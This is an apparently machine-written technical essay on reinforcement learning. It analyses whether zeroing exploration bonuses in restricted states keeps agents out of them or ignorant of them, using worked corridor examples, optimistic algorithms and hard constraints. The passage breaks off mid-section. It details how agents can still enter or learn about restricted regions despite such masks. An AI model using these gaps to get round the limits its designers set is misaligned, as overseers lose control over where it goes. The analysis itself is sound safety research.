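# Masking Curiosity and Count-Based Exploration Bonuses in Restricted States

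## Exploration bonuses, restricted states and what it means to mask them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts over time towards behaviour that earns more reward. In many tasks the reward is rare, so designers often add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching new situations or learning new things. The agent can earn this bonus both for knowledge the designer wants it to have and for knowledge the designer would rather keep from it. One proposed remedy, called a bonus mask, is to declare some situations restricted and set the bonus to zero in them, leaving it unchanged everywhere else. A mask is simple to write down but easy to overrate, because the agent may still learn things that earn it no bonus.

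The worry behind the proposal dates back to at least 2015, when *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* called for ethical boundaries on curious agents so that they would not intrude on the privacy of users or other agents. Whether masking provides such a boundary depends on how rewards affect an agent's behaviour.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which here is roughly where the robot stands and which doors are open. The robot chooses an action $a$, such as rolling one metre north, the world moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions in each state. The standard model, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) sets out in full, assumes that the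 next state depends only on the present state and action.

The task reward is the reward for the job itself, say 1 for each parcel delivered and 0 otherwise. An agent does not maximize the next reward alone. It maximizes the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The value of a state under a policy is this discounted sum, averaged over everything that might happen from there:

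$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

A state can have a high value even if it gives no reward. A corridor, for example, gives no reward but has a high value if it leads to the mail room, so a trained robot will go down it.

Rare rewards make this kind of learning slow. If a maze pays only at the exit, an agent that moves at random may never reach the exit, and then it has nothing to learn from. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual repair, which is to add a second, internally generated reward to the one from the environment:

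$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + b_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the exploration bonus, including a weight $\beta$ that the designer chooses. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that adding the bonus makes the agent solve a slightly different problem from the one its designer posed, and that if the bonus never fades, the agent can end up with a policy that is not the best one for the task. Designers therefore often shrink the weight during training or choose a bonus that fades on its own.

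### Three families of bonus

The oldest family still in wide use counts visits. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, counting the present visit, the bonus is

$$b(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, credit this form to Strehl and Littman in 2008. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) traces the older idea of giving extra credit to options the agent has tried only a few times to a 2002 rule for choosing among gambles with unknown payoffs. Counting works well on a small grid, but when states are camera images, they hardly ever recur exactly. Later methods therefore replace $N(s)$ with a pseudo-count, an estimate that treats similar states as repeat visits.

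Another family pays for bad predictions. The agent trains a model $f$ of its surroundings, and the bonus is the amount by which the model misses:

$$b_t = \beta\,\lVert f(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ turns what the agent observes into a list of numbers. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards of this type in 1991. According to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), they draw an agent to places where it has spent little time and to places that behave in complicated ways. They also draw it to noise. Suppose a screen in the corridor shows a fresh coin toss every second, coded as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, and the bonus never runs out. The literature calls this the noisy-TV problem.

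Information gain avoids the trap by paying for changes in belief. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the agent is unsure about, $p(\theta)$ for its beliefs before some new data $D$ (the prior) and $p(\theta \mid D)$ for its beliefs afterwards (the posterior). The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$b = \beta \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(\theta)}$$

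If the robot gives even odds that a door is locked and then tries the handle, the bonus is exactly 1 bit (with $\beta = 1$). Trying the handle again yields 0. If the robot was already 90 per cent sure that the door was open, finding it open yields only 0.15 bits, while finding it locked would yield 3.3. An agent that already knows the coin is fair gets no bonus from the coin-toss screen. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this type shrink to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works. The formula measures the change that actually occurs, but many algorithms instead use its expected value, computed before the agent acts.

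None of the three bonuses guarantees that the agent which collects the most bonus also learns the most. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs an environment in which policies that maximize several standard bonuses gather strictly less evidence than other available policies. This difference between being rewarded for novelty and acquiring knowledge also limits what a mask can do.

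Most of these ideas were developed for mazes, robots and video games, but researchers now apply them to language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a curiosity bonus when training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and gained about 3 points on AIME, a competition-mathematics benchmark. Part of their bonus is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a response is under the model that produced it. They cap this part at a fraction of the task reward so that it cannot turn the penalty for a wrong answer into a gain. They had first tried a count-based bonus, which worked badly because most solutions fell into the same few cells of the counting scheme. This problem matters for masks too, because a designer who cannot distinguish between states cannot specify which ones are restricted. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, do use count-based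 rewards for language-model reasoning. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen other attempts to make language models explore, including one that uses random network distillation, where the bonus is the error of a network that predicts the output of a fixed random network.

Researchers disagree about whether all of these bonuses count as curiosity. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object that a perplexity bonus depends on the model's own output and not on how the world responds, so it rewards varied answers more than discoveries. If they are right, masking that bonus would have very little to do with what the model has learned about the world.

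A retrieval agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closer to the kind of setting that masking assumes. The agent answers questions by looking up paragraphs, and it earned an extra 0.1 whenever the set of paragraphs it retrieved differed from the sets retrieved in all other attempts in the same training batch. The "state" here is a body of information, and a designer could mark some of the paragraphs as off limits. Training with the plain task reward expanded the agent's abilities more than training with the bonus did, although a hardware conflict ended the bonus run early, at step 700 of 1,000.

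### The mask

Write $R$ for the set of restricted states. All other states are permitted. The bonus mask changes the reward to

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + b_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_{t+1} \notin R]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent's new state lies outside $R$ and 0 if it lies inside. The task reward carries no such factor. If someone inside a restricted office is waiting for a parcel, the robot still earns its 1 for delivering it.

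The mask should test $s_{t+1}$, the state a step leads to, because the bonus for that step normally depends on the new observation from that state. If a programmer tested $s_t$ instead, the state the agent is leaving, the robot would collect the full bonus for rolling from the corridor into the office, even though the mask is meant to leave that step unrewarded.

A count-based bonus $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ reaches zero only when $N(s)$ is infinite, so masking a state gives it the bonus it would have if the agent had already visited it infinitely often. A restricted office that the robot has never entered therefore has a smaller bonus than a corridor it has crossed a thousand times. This equivalence applies only to the reward. The agent's model still contains nothing about the office, and it will start learning about the office if the robot enters.

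### Three interventions, three aims

People tend to mistake the mask for one of two stronger interventions, withholding from the learner whatever the agent observes in $R$ or barring the agent from $R$ altogether. Each of the three would change a different line of the training loop that Hou and colleagues give for their own bonus. In each pass, the policy picks an action and the agent takes it. The program then stores the transition in a replay buffer, the pool of past experience on which the agent's model of the world trains. Next it computes the bonus and adds it to the task reward, and finally it updates the policy on the total.

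Masking the bonus changes only the reward calculation. When a delivery takes the robot into the restricted office, the transition still goes into the buffer and the model still trains on it, so the model learns the office as well as any other room the robot has visited equally often.

Withholding observations changes the storage step. The robot may still enter the office and act there, but the model never trains on what happened inside. A thorough designer would also exclude those steps from the policy update, since a task reward earned in the office is information about the office. Withholding office transitions only from the model can make matters worse if a prediction-error bonus still applies there. The model can't improve its predictions about the office, so the error may stay high indefinitely and the policy update keeps rewarding visits. This follows from the formula for the bonus,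 not from an experiment.

Barring entry to $R$ restricts which actions the agent can choose. In *Guardian* (2025), an external function returns 1 or 0 for each state-action pair, and the policy may put probability only on actions that score 1. To close off $R$ this way, the designer has to know which actions lead there. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent in a grid world does not move east under the strictest safety setting, even though the exploration bonuses are much higher there. It does move east under a looser setting. The strict setting is almost the opposite of a mask, which removes the bonus but still allows entry.

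Designers may intervene for three different reasons. They may want the agent to have no incentive to enter $R$, never to enter it, or never to know what is there. The mask serves only the first aim, and only in part, because it removes only the incentive that comes from curiosity about $R$ itself. A task reward inside $R$ still attracts the agent. So does an unexplored area on the far side of $R$, since the value of entering a state includes the value of everything the agent can reach from it.

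Keeping the agent out of restricted states requires a constraint on its actions, and some experimental evidence suggests that adjusting the reward is not a substitute. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) compared the two approaches on simulated control tasks. With reward shaping meant to steer the agent away from undesired areas, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every setting tested, while a safety layer applied to the agent's actions brought violations to zero. Masking an exploration bonus, unlike that reward shaping, does not discourage entry, so it would probably prevent entry even less reliably.

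Keeping the agent ignorant of $R$ is harder still, because it can learn about $R$ from outside. A robot that has never entered a locked office can see into it from the corridor through a glass wall, and may work out a good deal about it from the rooms on either side. Neither barring entry nor filtering what the agent observes inside $R$ prevents this.

### Masking by location and masking by target

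The word "inside" is also ambiguous when the office has a glass wall. A location mask, like the formula above, depends on where the agent is when it observes something, so readings taken in the office earn no bonus and readings taken in the corridor earn the full one. A robot that studies the office through the glass from the corridor therefore collects the full bonus, although everything it learns is about the office.

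A target mask depends on what the agent observes, regardless of where the agent is, so the agent earns no bonus for looking through the glass. To apply a target mask, the designer has to split each bonus by subject. This is at least conceivable for information gain, because the beliefs are about particular things, but it has no obvious meaning for a count of visits.

*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022) makes the same distinction when it separates the situation that provokes a question from the situation that answers it, and it notes that ordinary intrinsic rewards do not separate the two. For an agent that works with text or data, the target of its curiosity may be the only usable criterion. Amayuelas and colleagues observe that such an agent may be trying to predict how a codebase responds to commands, or to test a hypothesis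 about a physical system, in an environment that seldom has a tidy set of states. The agent's location then means little more than which file it had open.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested this exact design, in which the bonus drops to zero in a declared region and everything else stays the same. The closest is *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019), which trained a robot hand to press a block without striking it hard. The researchers rewarded the hand for surprise about the force of its own impacts, but multiplied that bonus by an "acceptability" factor between 0 and 1 that fell as the impacts grew, so surprise at a violent blow added almost nothing to the reward. The hand learned to press gently, but because the researchers also penalised hard impacts directly,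 the result does not show what the fading bonus would have done alone. *SCPO* (2023) goes further than a mask by scaling the whole task reward down towards zero for unsafe actions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead treats novelty as a reason for a language model to hold back.

The evidence therefore has to come from worked examples and from theory and experiments on neighbouring questions. A worked example on a small grid shows by arithmetic what a count-based explorer does when one cell gives no bonus. A navigation task and a cliff-walking task show that whether a reward of zero attracts or repels an agent depends on the rewards around it. The mathematics of measurement shows how much an agent can infer about a restricted point from readings taken elsewhere, and how much must stay uncertain. Viteri and colleagues devised an alarm machine that bears on whether a withheld answer can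 reach an agent that merely waits. Work on bonus-driven explorers helps determine whether visits pile up on the permitted states next to $R$. Experiments with language models test whether a model can reconstruct facts that its trainers removed from the training data. AutoDiscovery, a research system rewarded for surprising results, raises the practical question of where in a working system a mask would go.

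## A count-based explorer facing a restricted cell: a worked example

A short proof shows that an agent with a bonus mask never earns an exploration bonus for arriving in a restricted state, but the agent may still enter one. We can use a seven-cell floor plan to show why and to calculate when a masked agent will do so.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose that every state $s$ pays a fixed bonus $b(s)$, the same on every visit, and that the agent follows a policy $\pi$ from some starting state. Leaving task reward aside, its masked exploration return is the discounted sum of the bonuses it collects:

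$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, b(s_{t+1}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_{t+1} \notin R]$$

Write $d^{\pi}(s)$ for the expected number of arrivals in $s$, with later arrivals counting for less:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \Pr(s_{t+1} = s)$$

The guarantee is that

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{s \notin R} d^{\pi}(s)\, b(s)$$

To prove it, group the terms of $G$ by state instead of by time. In expectation, the arrivals in a state $s$ contribute $d^{\pi}(s)\, b(s)\, \mathbf{1}[s \notin R]$. The last factor is 0 for every restricted state and 1 for every permitted one, so only the permitted states remain in the sum. (Because the bonuses are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, all the sums are finite and the regrouping is legitimate.)

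A robot that spends an hour studying a restricted office earns no exploration bonus for it, so a designer could multiply the bonus of every restricted state by a million without changing any policy's expected return.

The guarantee covers entering the office, not actions taken there. When the robot leaves the office for a permitted room it has never visited, it receives that room's full bonus, even though it chose to move while still in the office.

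Real count-based bonuses shrink with every visit rather than staying fixed. *DORA the Explorer* (Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein, 2018) points out that this breaks the standard model, because the reward then depends on the agent's history as well as its present state and action. The guarantee still holds for exact visit counts, because in any single run the restricted arrivals contribute zero and a visit to the office leaves the corridor's count unchanged. With prediction-error and information-gain bonuses, however, the model that determines the corridor's bonus also trains on what the robot saw in the office, so a visit there can raise or lower the bonus the robot later receives in the corridor.

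The formula also shows a limit of the guarantee. The sum covers only permitted states, but $d^{\pi}(s)$ counts every arrival in a permitted state, including arrivals through $R$.

### Two ways to the storeroom

This example is invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A delivery robot at its dock can take two routes to a storeroom, C, which is permitted but has just been unlocked, so the robot has never visited it. The short route passes through one restricted cell, an office the robot has also never visited. The long route passes through four permitted corridor cells that the robot has visited often on its daily rounds. All doors are one-way and the robot must move at every step, so it cannot collect extra bonuses by going back and forth. The episode ends when it reaches C. There is no task reward, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ on its $N$-th visit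 to a cell.

The robot also needs a map so that it can plan ahead. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a bonus added to the reward raises an action's value only after the agent has taken that action, so it cannot prompt a first visit. The robot avoids this problem by using the map to calculate the reward, including any bonus, that it would receive on its next visit to each cell. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an established algorithm of roughly this type, MBIE-EB, which estimates the environment's dynamics and rewards, then adds a count-based bonus to the estimated rewards.

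Without a mask, the short route pays 1 for the office and then 1 for the storeroom, one step later:

$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$$

With the mask, the office pays nothing and the route is worth 0.9. The long route pays the corridor bonus $b$ four times and then the storeroom bonus:

$$b\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.9^4 \times 1 = 3.439\,b + 0.6561$$

If the robot's next visit to each corridor cell would be its hundredth, $b$ is 0.1 and the long route through the corridor is worth 1.00. The route through the office is worth 1.9 without the mask, so an unmasked robot would take it. The mask lowers that value to 0.9, so in this case the robot takes the corridor, as the mask's designer hoped.

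The result depends on how often the robot has visited the corridor, however. Setting $3.439\,b + 0.6561$ equal to 0.9 gives $b \approx 0.0709$, which a corridor cell reaches at about its 199th visit. From then on, the masked robot goes through the office.

| Next visit to each corridor cell | Bonus $b$ | Value of corridor route | Unmasked robot (office route worth 1.9) | Masked robot (office route worth 0.9) |
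|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 4.095 | corridor | corridor |
| 8th | 0.354 | 1.872 | office | corridor |
| 100th | 0.100 | 1.000 | office | corridor |
| 198th | 0.0711 | 0.9005 | office | corridor |
| 199th | 0.0709 | 0.8999 | office | office |
| 1,000th | 0.0316 | 0.765 | office | office |

Without the mask the robot would switch to the office at the eighth visit, so the mask postpones the switch but does not prevent it. What kept the robot in the corridor was the small amount of novelty left there. Once that is gone, the comparison is between 0.9 and 0.6561, and the shorter route wins simply because it gets the robot to the storeroom sooner. (If every step also cost the robot something, it would switch earlier.)

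Each row of the table assumes that the storeroom is still new, with a bonus of 1. If its bonus is $v$ instead, the masked robot takes the short route when $b$ is less than $0.0709\,v$, which requires the corridor cells to have had about 199 times as many visits as the storeroom. The robot's own trips to the storeroom therefore do not weaken the deterrent, because they reduce the storeroom's novelty much faster than the corridor's. After one such trip, the corridor would have to reach its 398th visit before the robot switched to the short route. The danger arises when the robot has routinely used the permitted area for a long time and something new then opens on the far side of the office.

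The switching point also depends on the other numbers. If the storeroom led to one more unvisited room, so that reaching it was worth 1.9, the robot would switch at the 56th visit. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would not switch until about the 18,000th visit, because a patient robot loses very little by taking the longer route. A designer who tested the mask on a patient agent in a new building might well conclude, wrongly, that the mask kept the agent out.

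### Value passes through the restricted cell

The masked office gives no bonus, but it has a value of 1 because the robot's next step from there gives a reward of 1. At the dock, one step earlier, that value is discounted to 0.9. A planner computes values backwards in this way, from each reward to the states that lead to it. The mask sets the office's bonus to zero, but later rewards still add to the value of the office and the states before it.

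Designers of explorers want novelty to spread backwards like this. Choshen and colleagues argue that an action's exploratory value should include everything the agent could learn on the path that follows, not just in the next step. In their tests on a small "bridge" task, the agent learned faster when exploratory value spread further. Wahab and colleagues pursue the same goal, which they call deep exploration. Switching this spreading off altogether would keep novelty beyond the office from drawing the robot in, but it would also make the robot explore poorly everywhere else.

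A robot that has no map and learns values only from its own experience would not find the shortcut straight away. It would first have to pass through the office, perhaps on a random move or to make a delivery. After that, the storeroom's value would begin to spread back to the office door. Early tests of such a robot could therefore make a mask look more effective than it is.

The mask discourages lingering. If the rules allowed the robot to wait in the office, one extra step there would lower the value of the masked route from 0.9 to 0.81, while an unmasked robot would earn a second office bonus by waiting. But the masked robot does not need to linger to learn, since its model still trains on whatever it sees on the way through. If the restricted information is on a whiteboard in the office, the robot may learn it in a single step.

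### Task reward inside the office

Suppose a parcel is waiting in the office and collecting it gives a task reward of 1. The masked short route is now worth $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, the same as before the mask. When the corridor route is worth 1.00, any task reward above 0.1 in the office is enough to bring the robot in.

This leak grows during training. As the designer shrinks the weight on the exploration bonus towards zero, the masked and unmasked rewards converge. The mask can therefore influence behaviour only while the robot is still exploring. After that, the task reward alone determines how often the robot enters the office, and it will keep entering if doing so earns more task reward.

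### Optimism that the mask does not reach

A mask multiplies the bonus term in the reward, but many algorithms encourage exploration partly or entirely through optimistic assumptions about what the agent has not yet tried.

R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) has no bonus term. The agent starts with a deliberately false model in which every action in every state earns the largest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where every action earns that reward forever. The agent plans as if this model were true, so it explores by pursuing rewards that mostly do not exist. When it has tried an action often enough, the program marks the action as known and replaces the false reward and transition with what the agent observed.

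If the delivery robot uses a model like this, with a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, entering the office looks worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, whereas the masked count-based planner valued it at 0.9. Masking the exploration bonus has no effect, because there is no bonus to multiply. The optimism also lasts well beyond the first few visits. The threshold in Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm includes the term $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ is roughly how long a good policy takes to get close to its long-run average reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the designer will accept. With seven cells, $T = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that term is about 2.7 billion tries of each action, though any practical version would use far fewer.

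*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* presents R-MAX differently, as adding an explicit bonus, equal to the largest possible reward, to every transition the agent does not yet know well. A mask could remove that bonus for transitions into the office. Whether masking has any effect may therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the algorithm.

Optimistic starting values work similarly. Many agents keep an action value, usually written $Q(s,a)$, that estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. If all these estimates start high, an action's estimate falls after the agent tries it, and the agent moves on to actions whose estimates are still high. Amin and colleagues treat this as a type of bonus for untried actions, and Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, make the equivalence exact for one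 algorithm. That algorithm starts every estimate at $H$, the number of steps in an episode, and the first update completely overwrites the starting value. The agent would behave identically if the estimates started at zero and the program added $H$ to the estimate for every action the agent had never taken.

With slower learning, the hidden bonus lasts longer. Suppose every estimate starts at 10 and each update moves an estimate one tenth of the way towards the latest evidence. The robot enters the office and the mask pays it nothing. The update combines the old estimate with that zero and with the still optimistic estimate for the next step:

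$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 10) = 9.9$$

One unrewarded visit has lowered the apparent value of entering the office by only 1 per cent.

The best evidence that optimism can drive exploration without any reward comes from Choshen and colleagues. Their agent learns a second set of values for a copy of its task in which every reward is zero, as if a designer had masked the entire world and removed the task as well. These values start at 1 and their true level is 0, so they fall as the agent gains experience. If nothing spreads back from later states, a value after $n$ visits is $(1-\alpha)^n$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, so its logarithm acts as a visit counter. On a longer version of the bridge task, agents guided by these values were the first to reach low error, while an ordinary count-based method failed to converge.

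Some newer methods deliberately place the bonus outside the reward. Rashid and colleagues keep an ordinary count-based bonus in the reward, but also add $C/(N(s,a)+1)^M$, where $C$ and $M$ are constants, to an action's estimated value, both when the agent chooses an action and when it uses the next state's value to update the current one. Masking only the reward would leave both extra terms in place, and each term is largest, at $C$, for an action the agent has never taken. Wahab and colleagues also add their bonus when the agent chooses an action. They train a set of networks to match random value functions and use the largest error as the bonus, since errors tend to be large where the agent has not been. On several classic exploration tasks, this did better than two methods that put the bonus in the reward. If designers follow such results, masks on the reward will miss more of what makes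 agents explore.

Neural networks add a less predictable kind of optimism. Rashid and colleagues trained ten small networks, all with high initial outputs, on the same few data points. The networks disagreed widely away from those points. An agent that has never entered the office may therefore give it a high value just because it resembles rooms that gave high rewards. This optimism would be unintended, and a mask has no effect on it until the agent has entered the office and received a bonus of zero.

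A designer could check for hidden optimism by setting the task reward to zero, marking every state as restricted and watching what the agent does. If it still seeks out new states more than a random walk would, something other than the masked bonus is driving the exploration.

### What a hard constraint does differently

A hard constraint restricts the robot's actions instead of changing its rewards. In the corridor example, the designer deletes the action that leads from the dock into the office. The value of being at the dock is then the value of the best permitted action, which is to take the corridor. *Guardian* applies the constraint to the learning rule as well as to the robot's behaviour. Value updates use only the permitted actions at the next state, so no value passes back through a forbidden one.

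The difference is easiest to see when the reward is large. Suppose the storeroom reward is 1,000 instead of 1, with the corridor bonus still at 0.1. A masked robot values the short route at 900 and the long one at about 656, so it goes through the office. A constrained robot takes the long route because the short one is not among its options.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* uses the same separation for an agent that is unsure of the terrain. The agent maximizes task reward plus exploration bonus, but must be able to return home with at least a chosen probability. In the case where the agent declined to move east despite much higher bonuses there, the way back depended on the height of one square it had not seen. Four of the five possible heights left the return path open, so the move was safe with probability 0.8. The strictest setting required a probability of 1.0, so the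 agent could not make the move, however large the bonus. The paper notes that its method can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, which is closer to what a designer would want for restricted states.

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that does not initially know which states are safe. The agent keeps a list of states certified as safe with high probability and plans only over that list. It also keeps a longer list of states that might be safe. A high reward estimate outside the certified list can lead the agent to keep checking which states are safe, and so affect how far the certified list grows, but it cannot make the agent enter a state before that state is certified.

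Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give a short proof of safety for a faster successor to this method. The agent starts with a list of states it knows are safe. Each state has a safety score, which must not fall below a threshold and can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If a listed state's score is at least 0.2 above the threshold and $L$ is 0.08, the value in their experiments, then every state within 2.5 units must also be safe. The agent adds those states to the list, takes new measurements from within the longer list, and repeats the step. Because every state on the list is safe, the agent never enters an unsafe one, provided that its estimates stay within their error bounds, which they do with a probability the designer chooses.

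Such guarantees depend on their assumptions. When Murali and colleagues reran Wachi and Sui's method on terrain data from Mars, it entered one unsafe state while expanding its list. They had set its confidence parameter by hand, so the run did not test the theorem under its stated conditions, but practitioners often have to do the same.

A mask needs far less than a constraint, because it only has to detect a restricted state when the robot arrives there. A constraint has to act before the robot moves, so the program must be able to identify which actions lead into $R$ and override the robot's choice. The constraint also needs a permitted starting point and at least one permitted action in every state the robot can reach, or the robot will eventually have no legal move. Wachi and Sui also require that the agent be able to get back from wherever it goes.

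If the designer has listed $R$ in advance and the map is reliable, these conditions are easy to meet, and the constraint can be exact rather than probable. The assumption about gradual change is then unnecessary. This helps because the assumption usually holds for slopes on Mars but can fail for files, since a confidential file can sit next to a public one.

If the map is unreliable, the designer needs some other form of prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious fallback policy that is assumed to be safe from the start. Its agent, SOOPER, switches to the fallback whenever a pessimistic forecast of total cost reaches a budget. During planning, each imagined path ends where the fallback would take over. The planner then adds only a low estimate of the task reward the fallback would earn from there, so novelty beyond that point adds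 nothing to the plan's value. If entering the office triggered the fallback, the value of the short route would exclude the storeroom's bonus, which the mask leaves in.

But SOOPER's guarantee applies to the expected total cost, not to particular states. If each step in the office had a cost of 1 and the budget were above zero, the robot could still enter occasionally. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability constraints on particular states to future work.

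Constraints can help exploration. In a simulated survey of Mars in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, a rover with a required return probability of 0.98 removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain as an unconstrained rover, which soon got stuck in a crater. But a robot that can leave the office freely gains nothing from staying out, and the constraint may keep it from learning things the designer wanted it to know. If someone blocked the corridor, the masked robot would still reach the storeroom through the office, while the constrained robot would never see the storeroom.

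## Why a reward of zero is not neutral: a navigation task and a cliff-walking task

In the corridor example, the mask kept the robot out of the office only while the corridor cells still gave a noticeable bonus, because the office's reward of zero was then lower than the alternatives. If the alternatives have negative rewards, a reward of zero attracts the agent instead, so a designer can't predict a mask's effect without looking at the surrounding rewards.

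### A zero that attracts

*No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) demonstrates the attraction with a small navigation task. An agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left to the bottom right, one tile at a time. Each step gives a reward of −1, which encourages short routes. On some tiles, any move may land the agent in an unsafe state that ends the episode, much as a vehicle might get stuck in rough terrain. A separate safety constraint caps the probability of entering that state at 0.9, which is very permissive.

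The researchers compare three routes, all of which satisfy the constraint. The total reward each one earns, on average, depends on what the agent receives on entering the unsafe state:

| Reward on entering the unsafe state | Riskiest route | Intended route | Most cautious route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3.8 | −8 |
| −10 | −11.75 | −4.8 | −8 |
| −100 | −90.5 | −13.8 | −8 |

The agent takes the intended route only when the reward for entering the unsafe state is −10. With a reward of 0, the riskiest route scores best, because entering the unsafe state ends the episode and so avoids the remaining step penalties. With −100, the agent takes a longer route to avoid a risk that the constraint would have allowed.

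In the table, lowering the unsafe reward from 0 to −10 reduces the riskiest route's expected return by 8.75, so that route must end in the unsafe state with probability 0.875. The same calculation gives 0.1 for the intended route and 0 for the cautious one. The intended route therefore has the highest expected return when the unsafe reward is between about −42 and −1.03. These limits depend on the length and risk of every route, so, as Van Havermaet and colleagues point out, a designer would already have to know the best route to choose the right number.

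### Why the surrounding rewards matter

Suppose that entering a state pays nothing and ends the episode, while staying out means taking three more steps first. If each step costs 1, staying out is worth −3 and the agent prefers to enter. If each step instead pays a bonus of 0.5, staying out is worth 1.5 and the agent avoids the state. (Both totals ignore discounting.)

An experiment with Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows the second effect. A car in a valley has to build up enough momentum to reach a flag on a slope, and it receives a reward of −1 at every step. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) added a bonus for being far from the lowest point of the valley. The car learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the episode and cut off the bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that bonuses repeated at every step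 can favour longer episodes.

Entering a restricted office usually does not end the episode, so the agent compares the office's zero reward with the rewards in other rooms. Only the differences between rewards affect its decisions, because in a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy. The mask deters the agent because ordinary exploration bonuses are never negative, so a masked state has the lowest bonus in the building.

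Two design choices would reverse this. If the designer zeroes the whole reward in the office instead of only the bonus, and every step elsewhere gives a reward of -1, the office becomes the only place where the robot can wait without a penalty. If the designer penalises novelty, as some cautious systems do, masking that penalty removes a reason to avoid an unfamiliar office.

The comparison with other rewards is explicit in policy-gradient training, a common way to train agents. The program makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the agent gets on average from the same state, and less likely if it led to less. This difference is the advantage:

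$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the robot is at a junction and is equally likely to enter the corridor, which gives a bonus of 0.6, or the masked office, which gives zero. If we ignore later rewards, the average is 0.3. Subtracting it gives the corridor an advantage of 0.3 and the office an advantage of −0.3, so training makes the robot less likely to enter the office, just as a penalty would. If the corridor gave −0.6 instead, the office would have an advantage of +0.3 and training would make the robot more likely to enter it. The preference comes from the gap of 0.6 that was already there, but subtracting the average turns a masked zero into a penalty whenever the average is positive.

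### Masking the advantage instead of the reward

Van Havermaet and colleagues wanted the reward in the unsafe state to have no influence in either direction. They started from Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that maximizes reward while keeping some quantity below a limit, here the probability of reaching the unsafe state. Their version, Masked Constrained Policy Optimization (MCPO), masks the estimates the algorithm learns from.

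CPO's advantage estimate is built from residuals, which measure how much better or worse each step turned out than the agent expected:

$$\Delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

No reward follows the unsafe state, so its value is 0. If the reward for entering it is also 0, the residual is $-V(s_t)$. An agent that expected to lose 5 more points gets a residual of +5, which reinforces the action that led to the unsafe state, while an agent that expected to gain 5 gets −5. Setting the reward to zero therefore leaves a signal as large as the return the agent expected from the rest of the episode.

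MCPO instead sets the whole residual to zero whenever the next state is the unsafe one, written $s_{\text{unsafe}}$:

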